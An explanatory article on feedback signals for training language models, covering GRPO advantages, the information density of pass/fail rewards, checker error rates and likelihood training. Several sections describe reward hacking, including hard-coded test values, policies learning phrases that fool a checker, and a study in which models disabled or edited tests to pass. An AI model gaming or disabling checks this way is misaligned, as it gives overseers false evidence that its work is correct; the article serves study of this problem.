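# Feedback signals in AI training: likelihood objectives, learned reward models and exact checkers

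## How a training signal changes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make some outputs more probable and others less. The training signal is the measurement that determines which outputs become more or less probable. It may be the probability the model gives to an existing text, the score from a second model fitted to human judgements, or the result of a program that checks the output. Checking programs were the last of the three to become prominent. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were the first models successfully trained with them, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

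### The policy, and two routes for feedback

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *GMTS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the usual formulation. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A sampler draws one token from that distribution, and the process repeats until an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a short answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18.

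In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model is a policy because it defines a probability distribution over the outputs it may give to a prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, including its reasoning and any actions, such as running code. Training shifts the distribution that later rollouts are sampled from.

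Feedback changes a language model through either a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. In the simplest case, someone supplies a text, and the loss is high when the model gives that text a low probability. With a reward, the model samples its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

Software for reinforcement learning usually computes a value labelled "loss" too, but OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course, warns against reading it as an ordinary loss. An ordinary loss is computed on fixed data that does not depend on the parameters being trained, whereas the reinforcement-learning version needs fresh samples from the current policy. Its value also does not measure performance, and it can keep falling on one batch of data while the average reward collapses.

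The two routes change the model in mostly the same way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, writes both as one kind of update. For each token of an output, the update takes the parameter change that raises the token's log-probability and multiplies it by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for supplied text. For a sampled output, it depends on the reward and can be negative, which makes the output less likely.

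### One program, three ways to grade it

Lambert gives the example of writing a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. All three families of signal can train a model on this task, but each measures something different.

With a likelihood objective, a developer trains the model to assign higher probability to the tokens of a solution that a human programmer wrote. If the programmer wrote a short recursive function, a loop that computes the same numbers gets no credit because it is not the supplied text. The target includes the programmer's variable names as well as the logic.

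To build a learned reward model, a developer has reviewers compare pairs of programs and fits a model to their preferences. The reward model then scores what the language model being trained writes. It can reward readability, which is hard to define with a rule. But it estimates reviewers' preferences without running the code, so a tidy program with an off-by-one error may outscore an ugly one that works.

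An exact checker runs the Fibonacci program and tests its output. Lambert's tests require that fib(0) equal 0, fib(1) equal 1 and fib(10) equal 55. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. A recursive version and a loop earn the same reward if both pass. Readability doesn't affect the reward, and neither does the program's behaviour on any number other than 0, 1 and 10.

The reward model and the checker can be used in the same training procedure. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the same objective, the expected reward of outputs sampled from the policy. The reward comes from a preference model in RLHF and from a verification function in RLVR. The choice of signal is therefore largely separate from the choice of algorithm.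 *DeepSeekMath* used the scores of a learned reward model to train with its new algorithm. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, used a close variant of that algorithm with a rule that compares the final answer with a known one.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and grades each one. It then raises the probability of rollouts graded above the group's average and lowers that of rollouts graded below it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and *DAPO* sampled 16. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average as that estimate, which avoids the computation needed to train a second network.

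The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a checker accepts 2 of 8 rollouts, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by 7 instead of 8 gives advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

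Only the comparison matters, so the scale of the reward drops out. *DAPO* pays −1 for a wrong answer where others pay 0, and the advantages come out the same. The size of the push does depend on how many rollouts succeed:

| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

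Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts get the same reward, a bias that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's trade-offs. In a group of eight rollouts, a success gets the largest possible positive advantage when the other seven fail.

When the grader scores only the finished output, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a proof reaches the correct final answer despite a muddled step, training reinforces that step too. The algorithm also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. At the common setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%. *DAPO* points out that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, whereas a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Rare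 behaviour therefore takes many steps to become common, and *DAPO* raised the limit on increases to 0.28 to speed this up.

When all 8 rollouts pass or all 8 fail, as in the last row of the table, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, so the policy learns nothing from that group. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a prompt with no correct rollouts also gives no gradient under three algorithms other than GRPO.

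Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 8 attempts in about 66% of groups, while one that solves it half the time will produce a uniform group less than 1% of the time. In one run with the *DAPO* method, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) discarded 60.7% of the prompt groups it generated. *DAPO* drops uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 when this filter was added, but the filter came after the method's other changes and might have a different effect without them.

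Uniform groups don't explain every failure to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts contributed to training with groups of 8. The hardest class of prompts contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. But each of the 156 hard prompts in the analysis contributed at least once across the five runs, and 22.4% of them improved slowly despite getting at least as much exposure as the average learnable prompt.

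### The KL penalty

Many training runs add a second term to the objective, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The penalty grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy may improve its reward but is penalised for raising the probability of outputs that were unlikely under the reference model. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. When all outputs in a group receive the same reward, the advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty acts on the policy, moving it back towards the reference model.

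The main reason to penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point is that learned reward models are trained on a certain kind of output, and their scores become less trustworthy as the policy's outputs move away from that kind. An answer checker does not have this problem. *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

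That argument is not conclusive for every set-up. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term made GRPO collapse when the only reward came at the end of the task, with errors increasing over training. Those were controlled experiments on models trained from scratch. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the rollouts, so it served more to stabilize the updates than to preserve an earlier model. In either role, the penalty limits how far the policy changes, whether or not the change is an improvement.

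### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the designers want from the output, whether or not anything measures it. For the Fibonacci task, they want a function that is right for every n. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises instead, which here is given for passing three tests. A function that just returns the stored values 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 earns full reward but fails on every other input.

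Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized this gap in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true reward, if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Suppose one policy writes a correct function 60% of the time, another writes the stored-values function 90% of the time, and both write broken code otherwise. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the expected proxy reward from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the share of correct functions from 60% to zero, so the three tests are a hackable proxy.

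The paper shows how demanding the definition is with the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every time then scores 1 by the proxy and 2 by the true reward, while cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise nothing, scores 1.2 by both. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one is constant. A language model that samples its tokens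 acts at random, so in practice nearly every proxy for its work is hackable.

The theorem shows that reward hacking is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. Pan and co-authors tested nine hand-built proxies in 2022 and reported that five led to reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a test does not separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones if only a rescaled copy of the true reward can pass it. Under its alternative definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs only when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

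This threshold is useful for theory but lenient for engineering. If training raises the share of correct functions from 60% to 85% and the share of functions that rely on stored values from 0% to 10%, the policy has improved on its reference but has also learned to cheat. Reward hacking during a training run is therefore best defined slightly more broadly, as a rise in the proxy reward while either performance on the intended objective falls or outputs bypass that objective, as the functions with stored values do.

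Whether a model finds flawed outputs that score well depends heavily on how it receives feedback. A model trained with a loss on fixed text does not search for outputs that a grader would score highly, so it can pick up errors, such as functions that return stored values, only to the extent that the text contains them or something similar. When a model is trained with a reward, each group of rollouts is a small search, and the update makes whatever scored well more likely in the next group.

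Some methods fall between the two. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples outputs from the model, keeps those whose answers a grader marks correct, and trains the model on them with an ordinary loss. Any wrong output that the grader accepts therefore goes into the training data. *DeepSeekMath* compared variants of this method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Early in training, repeatedly sampling from the current model did about as well as sampling once from the initial model, but later it did clearly better. GRPO, which also makes failed outputs less likely, did better still.

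The fresh sampling that produced those gains also reinforces outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. If seven rollouts on the Fibonacci task are genuine attempts that fail and the eighth passes by returning stored values, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct program would have received in its place.

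## Measuring how strong a signal is

A training signal can be strong in four senses. Density is how much information the signal supplies per sample. Fidelity is how closely it agrees with the intended objective. Resistance to exploitation is how hard it is for the policy to find and keep producing flawed outputs that score well. Coverage is the range of tasks the signal can grade.

A signal can have some of these properties without the others. The three Fibonacci tests accept every correct function and reject most of the broken ones a programmer might write by accident, so their fidelity on genuine attempts is high. But they supply at most one bit per program, a function that only returns three stored values can pass them, and they can't grade anything except a Fibonacci function.

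*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks feedback on a single scale with five levels: none, adversarial, noisy, indirect and direct. At the direct level, which includes type checking and formal proof verification, a fixed procedure verifies every output immediately. Program testing is one level down because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove it correct. Zhao uses the scale to predict where more data and computing power will help. It is less useful for choosing a signal, because it merges properties that a designer has to weigh separately. For example, a type checker is immediate and deterministic, but it will accept a function that returns the wrong Fibonacci numbers as long as they are integers.

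### Density: bits per sample

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an event that is certain carries none, and halving the probability adds one bit. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/1000, revealing that answer supplies about 10 bits.

A pass/fail verdict on the model's own attempt usually supplies less. With probability p the attempt passes and the verdict carries −log₂ p bits; otherwise it carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is the binary entropy of p, which is the most that one verdict can supply on average:

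H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Revealed answer, bits | Pass/fail verdict, average bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The verdict has the higher value in the last row because its average includes failures, which are surprising when the model nearly always succeeds. But most of the training on a hard task takes place at the success rates in the upper rows.

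The information per attempt varies widely around the average of 0.011 bits. A pass carries the same 10 bits as the revealed answer, but the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one, and each failure supplies only about 0.0014 bits. In *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' exchanges on the subject, Rishabh Agarwal makes the related point that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. By the formula, those successes carry about 20 bits and 3.3 bits. GRPO follows the same principle to a limited extent by giving rare successes larger advantages.

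The gap widens as the output gets longer. Probabilities multiply across tokens, so their bits add. The three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 carries 1 + 1.32 + 0.15, or about 2.5 bits, and a supplied solution of several hundred tokens may carry hundreds. A checker that grades only the finished output returns one verdict, however long the output is.

### The case that reinforcement learning is short of information

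In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model gets from each token in pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a token can provide when pre-training starts. A partly trained model already predicts much of what comes next, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of the process. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token.

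Ord assumes that reinforcement learning rollouts are longer than 10,000 tokens, in line with the lengths DeepSeek had published for R1. One verdict per rollout then provides less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For long tasks carried out by AI agents, he guesses a million output tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derives an upper limit on how much information a policy-gradient update can carry about the reward. In methods such as GRPO, the advantage multiplies the parameter change that would make a rollout more probable. Given the training history, that parameter change depends only on the policy and the sampled text, so all the information about the reward comes through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the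 reward, regardless of model size.

The lab tested a prediction of this argument. In one of its runs, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which yields at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small added matrices while the original parameters stay fixed, and its smallest standard setting for that model has about 3 million parameters. If the bit count is right, those parameters should be more than enough to store that information. On two mathematics datasets, the smallest setting did perform as well as training the whole model. By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

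A ceiling on information doesn't measure what the model learns, and Ord adds that some bits are worth less than others, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Thinking Machines Lab restricts the one-bit figure to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract far more from a rollout. In *sft v rl*, Susan Zhang similarly attributes the limit to giving one binary reward per sequence, and says that rewards for intermediate steps or tokens would raise it. In on-policy distillation, for example, a stronger model grades every token the policy writes. Replacing pass/fail with partial credit also raises the ceiling, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

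Ord also hypothesizes that reinforcement learning may produce great depth on the tasks it trains but add little breadth, because it supplies too little information to improve thousands of other skills along the way. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as a precedent, including one that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

### The reply that the few bits are the relevant ones

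Reinforcement learning produces large gains on difficult tasks, sometimes quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a millionfold gap in efficiency. The usual explanation is that most of the bits a likelihood objective supplies concern details nobody cares about. Nothing in a supplied Fibonacci program marks its logic as more important than its variable names. A pass/fail verdict supplies one bit, but that bit concerns whether the program works.

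*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the reward, H(R), to limit how much a model can learn from it. If a model attempts a prompt k times, it gets at most k × H(R) bits of useful information, and the rest of the sampled text is noise. Only features that affect success correlate with the reward, so over repeated sampling the relevant differences accumulate while the others cancel. A model trained on supplied solutions has no reward to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so it has to store both.

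They tested the idea by adding 13 parameters to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion, and training only the added ones. Those 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on supplied solutions reached 83%. With 120 trained parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. The reinforcement-learning run attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so it produced at most 90,000 bits of reward, far more than the 208 bits that the 13 parameters could hold.

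The true gain on GSM8K is unclear, because the paper gives the same untrained model a score of 88.2% in another experiment, where training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8%. The harder benchmarks are better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. The comparison with supplied solutions also changes two things at once, since the model did not write those solutions. Tiny updates had much less effect on Llama models than on Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm with an AI research lab, found that reinforcement learning with few trainable parameters often gives sub-optimal results because the reward is sparse. Its researchers therefore train a large model first and then compress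 the result to a few kilobytes.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. The bit count explains why reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained model that sometimes succeeds, and why a very small update can store what the model learns. It doesn't explain why the gains are so large, because it doesn't measure how useful each bit is. The reply explains the gains if the model already has most of the knowledge the task requires and training only has to get the model to use it, for instance by making it reason for longer. But 208 bits can't store a new language or a new set of facts, so the reply gives no reason to expect the same efficiency where the model lacks the knowledge.

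Neither side explains a finding that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes as still disputed. Random rewards, which contain no information about correctness, raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A rise in a benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of how much a model learned from the feedback signal.

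### Fidelity: error rates, J and selection error

The argument that all of a verdict's one bit is relevant assumes that the verdict is right. Two error rates describe how often a grader that accepts or rejects outputs is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Both rates depend on what the designers mean by right. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the intended objective includes valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

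Suppose that errors are random, in the sense that the chance of one depends only on whether the output is right. A right output then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong output earns an average equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

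GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the only signal left is J, the mean reward of right outputs minus that of wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that after GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the average advantage of right outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. When J is positive, training drives the share of wrong outputs towards zero. When J is zero, the policy drifts without direction, and when J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate.

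Consider a checker with a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so that J = 0.88. The policy makes 1,000 attempts at an easy prompt and 1,000 at a hard one:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | 500 | 10 |
| Right attempts accepted | 450 | 9 |
| Wrong attempts accepted | 10 | about 20 |
| Share of accepted attempts that are right | 98% | 31% |

J is the same in both columns because it depends only on the checker, whereas the last row also depends on how often the policy succeeds. The last row matters to anyone collecting accepted outputs as a dataset. On hard prompts, more than two-thirds of the outputs in that dataset would be wrong.

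Training can still improve the model on the hard prompt. The checker accepts a right output 45 times as often as a wrong one, so keeping only accepted outputs multiplies the odds of being right by 45. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted set exactly would go from 1% right to 31%, and a second round would take it to 95%. This works only if the checker's errors remain random.

The errors do slow learning more on the hard prompt. In the model that Rad and colleagues use, the share of wrong outputs, w, falls at a speed proportional to (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)². With the error rates above, the policy learns the easy prompt 12% more slowly than it would with a perfect checker, and the hard prompt 48% more slowly. The scarcity of right outputs is a larger obstacle. Even with a perfect checker, progress on the hard prompt would be about 127 times slower than on the easy one.

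J applies only to graders with two verdicts, but selection error also works for graders that give scores. It is the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs of different true quality, with ties counting as one half. A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0, and random guessing has 0.5. When outputs are either right or wrong and the grader's errors are random and independent, selection error equals half the sum of the two error rates, or (1 − J)/2. It is 0.06 for the checker in the example.

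Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured selection error in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks an action on the basis of ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and a model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough to calculate which features matter in each. The researchers then built deliberately flawed graders and tested them on prepared explanations:

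| Grader | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 |
| Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 30% of the time | 0.308 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 |
| Checks whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.132 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 |

The grader in the first row always judges the decision correctly, but it can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one when both come with the same decision. A grader can therefore have perfect fidelity to one objective and none to another.

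### Exploitability depends on the policy

An error rate is an average over a set of outputs, usually sampled before training, but reinforcement learning changes which outputs the policy produces. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates random errors, whose rates stay constant during training, from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and on features of the output such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, which changes the error rate during training.

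Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any output containing a certain phrase, and the policy writes that phrase once in 1,000 outputs. Before training, the measured false-positive rate is at most about 0.1% and J is at least 0.999. With 256 rollouts per step, the phrase will appear about once every four steps. If the rest of the group fails, training reinforces that rollout as it would a correct answer. If the policy ends up writing the phrase every time, the checker will accept everything and J will fall to 0, even though the checker hasn't changed. A policy that never wrote the phrase could train on the same checker without harm.

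A checker's error rate, measured before training, can understate or overstate the harm its errors will do. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. In another of their comparisons, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer caused collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, caused only a plateau. Conversely, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that when policies were trained on test suites with natural gaps, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow, although the suites kept rewarding some programs with real bugs.

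Whether a policy learns to trigger an error depends largely on how often it already produces the trigger and how much the trigger raises the reward. The direction of the error also matters. Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average. Their two optimistic graders that checked for sufficient or relevant features ignored padding, so policies trained on them learned to cite extra features. Random misreading only diluted the signal, even though its selection error at the 30% setting was higher than either grader's. The grader that checked only the decision had the worst selection error, but the policy soon got every decision right. All rollouts then earned the same reward, and training stalled for lack of density.

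A flawed output can also harm training even if it never scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad output whose proxy reward lies between the policy's current average and the best output's reward. If the average is 0.2, the bad output scores 0.5 and the best scores 1, the grader ranks the two outputs correctly. But training still raises the bad output's probability because it scores above the average, and the policy may stall near it for a long time before moving on.

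### Coverage

Each kind of signal needs something different to grade a task. A likelihood objective needs existing text, so it covers everything people have written down but can't supply a solution nobody has found. A learned reward model needs reviewers who can tell a better output from a worse one. An exact checker needs a rule for judging correctness, which limits it to fewer tasks, but it can accept a correct proof or program unlike anything a person has written.

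A checker's coverage often declines gradually. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms. Training with a checker outside the domain it was built for may therefore run without obvious failure, but with much lower fidelity.

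The placement of the three families below is a first approximation, which the evidence on each family refines.

| Signal | Density | Fidelity | Resistance to exploitation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood objective | High: information from every token | High to the supplied text; to the task, only as good as that text | High: training does not search for outputs that fool a grader, though it copies errors in the text | Wide: any task with written examples |
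| Learned reward model | Low: usually one score per output, with at most a few useful bits | Moderate: an estimate of reviewers' preferences that worsens as the policy moves away from the outputs they judged | Low: the policy can search for outputs the model overrates | Wide: any task on which reviewers can compare outputs |
| Exact checker | Very low: at most one bit per output from a pass/fail verdict, and almost none when nearly all attempts pass or fail | High for the property the rule tests; uncertain for anything else the designers want | Varies: high if the rule captures the objective, low if the policy can reach a gap in it | Narrow: tasks with a rule for success |

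## Training on likelihood

A likelihood objective provides a training signal at every token, but the signal measures how well the model predicts the supplied text, so the result depends on how well that text suits the task. Developers mostly use likelihood as a loss on supplied solutions, though more recently they have also used it as a reward for reasoning that the model writes itself.

### Cross-entropy and its optimum

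The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of a supplied text, averaged over the data. If p(y) is the share of the data in which the text y follows a prompt, and q(y) is the probability the model gives it, then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data distribution, including the mistakes in the data.

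Suppose that 70% of the authors who answer a certain question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one:

| Model's probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy, bits |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.66 |

When 70% of the training examples for a question give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is also wrong 70% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has more than five times the loss, because it incurs 6.6 bits whenever the data contains the wrong answer. Cross-entropy also cannot mark an output as one to avoid, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one.

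The effect of these copied errors depends on whether the authors make the same mistake. In this example, a model that always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling will be wrong every time. But if the 70% had been split among seven wrong answers at 10% each, the right answer would be the most probable one, and the model would do better than its average author.

### Falsehoods without false data

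Cleaning the data removes copied errors but not all errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses computational learning theory to argue that language-model training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data had none. The argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular type of neural network. The paper's main illustration is obscure facts. None of three popular models gave the correct title or year of co-author Adam Kalai's dissertation.

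A model trained on likelihood can give false answers even when its training data contains only correct ones. Suppose a particular person's birthday appears too rarely for the model to store it, and nothing else in the data predicts it. The model then minimizes its expected loss by giving all 365 days equal probability, for a loss of 8.5 bits. A date sampled from that distribution will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The answer will also sound certain, because texts that mention birthdays usually state them without hedging. Giving probability to "I don't know" would increase the loss unless the data contained that reply.

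This reasoning holds only if the model falls short of the optimum, since a model that matched error-free data exactly would make no errors. The facts must also be ones the model can't infer from other facts, and the data must reward answering over abstaining. Developers can change what the data rewards by adding examples of admitting ignorance. But these examples have to match what the particular model doesn't know, or they will teach it to withhold facts it has stored.

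Another objection concerns the definition of a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The definition would count a new and correct theorem as a hallucination and an error on a Wikipedia page as a fact. Results proved in that framework therefore apply to departures from the source, which are the same as falsehoods only if the source is accurate and complete.

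### Drift on the model's own outputs

During likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the supplied text before it, but in use it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes how this difference can make errors compound. If the model makes an early mistake that never appears in the supplied texts, it has to continue from an unfamiliar position and drifts further from what it saw in training. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

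A model trained only on finished, expert work learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. For example, a Fibonacci program written by a skilled programmer doesn't show how to notice and fix an off-by-one error. The problem is worst for long outputs. If a model has a 1% chance of making an unfamiliar mistake at each of 100 steps, about 63% of its outputs will contain at least one.

### Hacks inherited from demonstrations

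When demonstrations contain a few hacks, a model can copy them, and reinforcement learning can then make them common. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file for its expression and the file that contains the tests. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass. The researchers separately checked whether the expression solved the original problem.

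Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally disabled the tests instead. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks of this kind.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the real task. They then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions and ran reinforcement learning again. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six now hacked: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose hacking rates started near zero and peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Contamination of 1.2% can therefore be enough to cause hacking, but it was not enough for most of the models.

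The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data mattered more than their number. In a second experiment, the fine-tuning set always had 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of rollouts at all three levels. At 5%, it was trained on only 100 hacks, fewer than in the first experiment, but they made up a larger share of the data.

The demonstrations also seem to affect which hack a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always disabled the tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never disabled them and instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

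The behaviour spread to ordinary programming problems in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, Khalifa and colleagues used a model judge to look for hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests. The share flagged rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which now wrote the expected values into its code. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the increase itself is more certain than its size.

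Removing the hacks from the demonstrations before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model then solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems, more than under any other remedy the researchers tried. This filter needs a trustworthy check of the real task, but only once for each demonstration, which is far fewer checks than testing every rollout during training would require.

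### Generalisation and forgetting

Fine-tuning on supplied text can also damage abilities that the text has nothing to do with. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and measured both its knowledge of the company and its ability to follow instructions:

| Training | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
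| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
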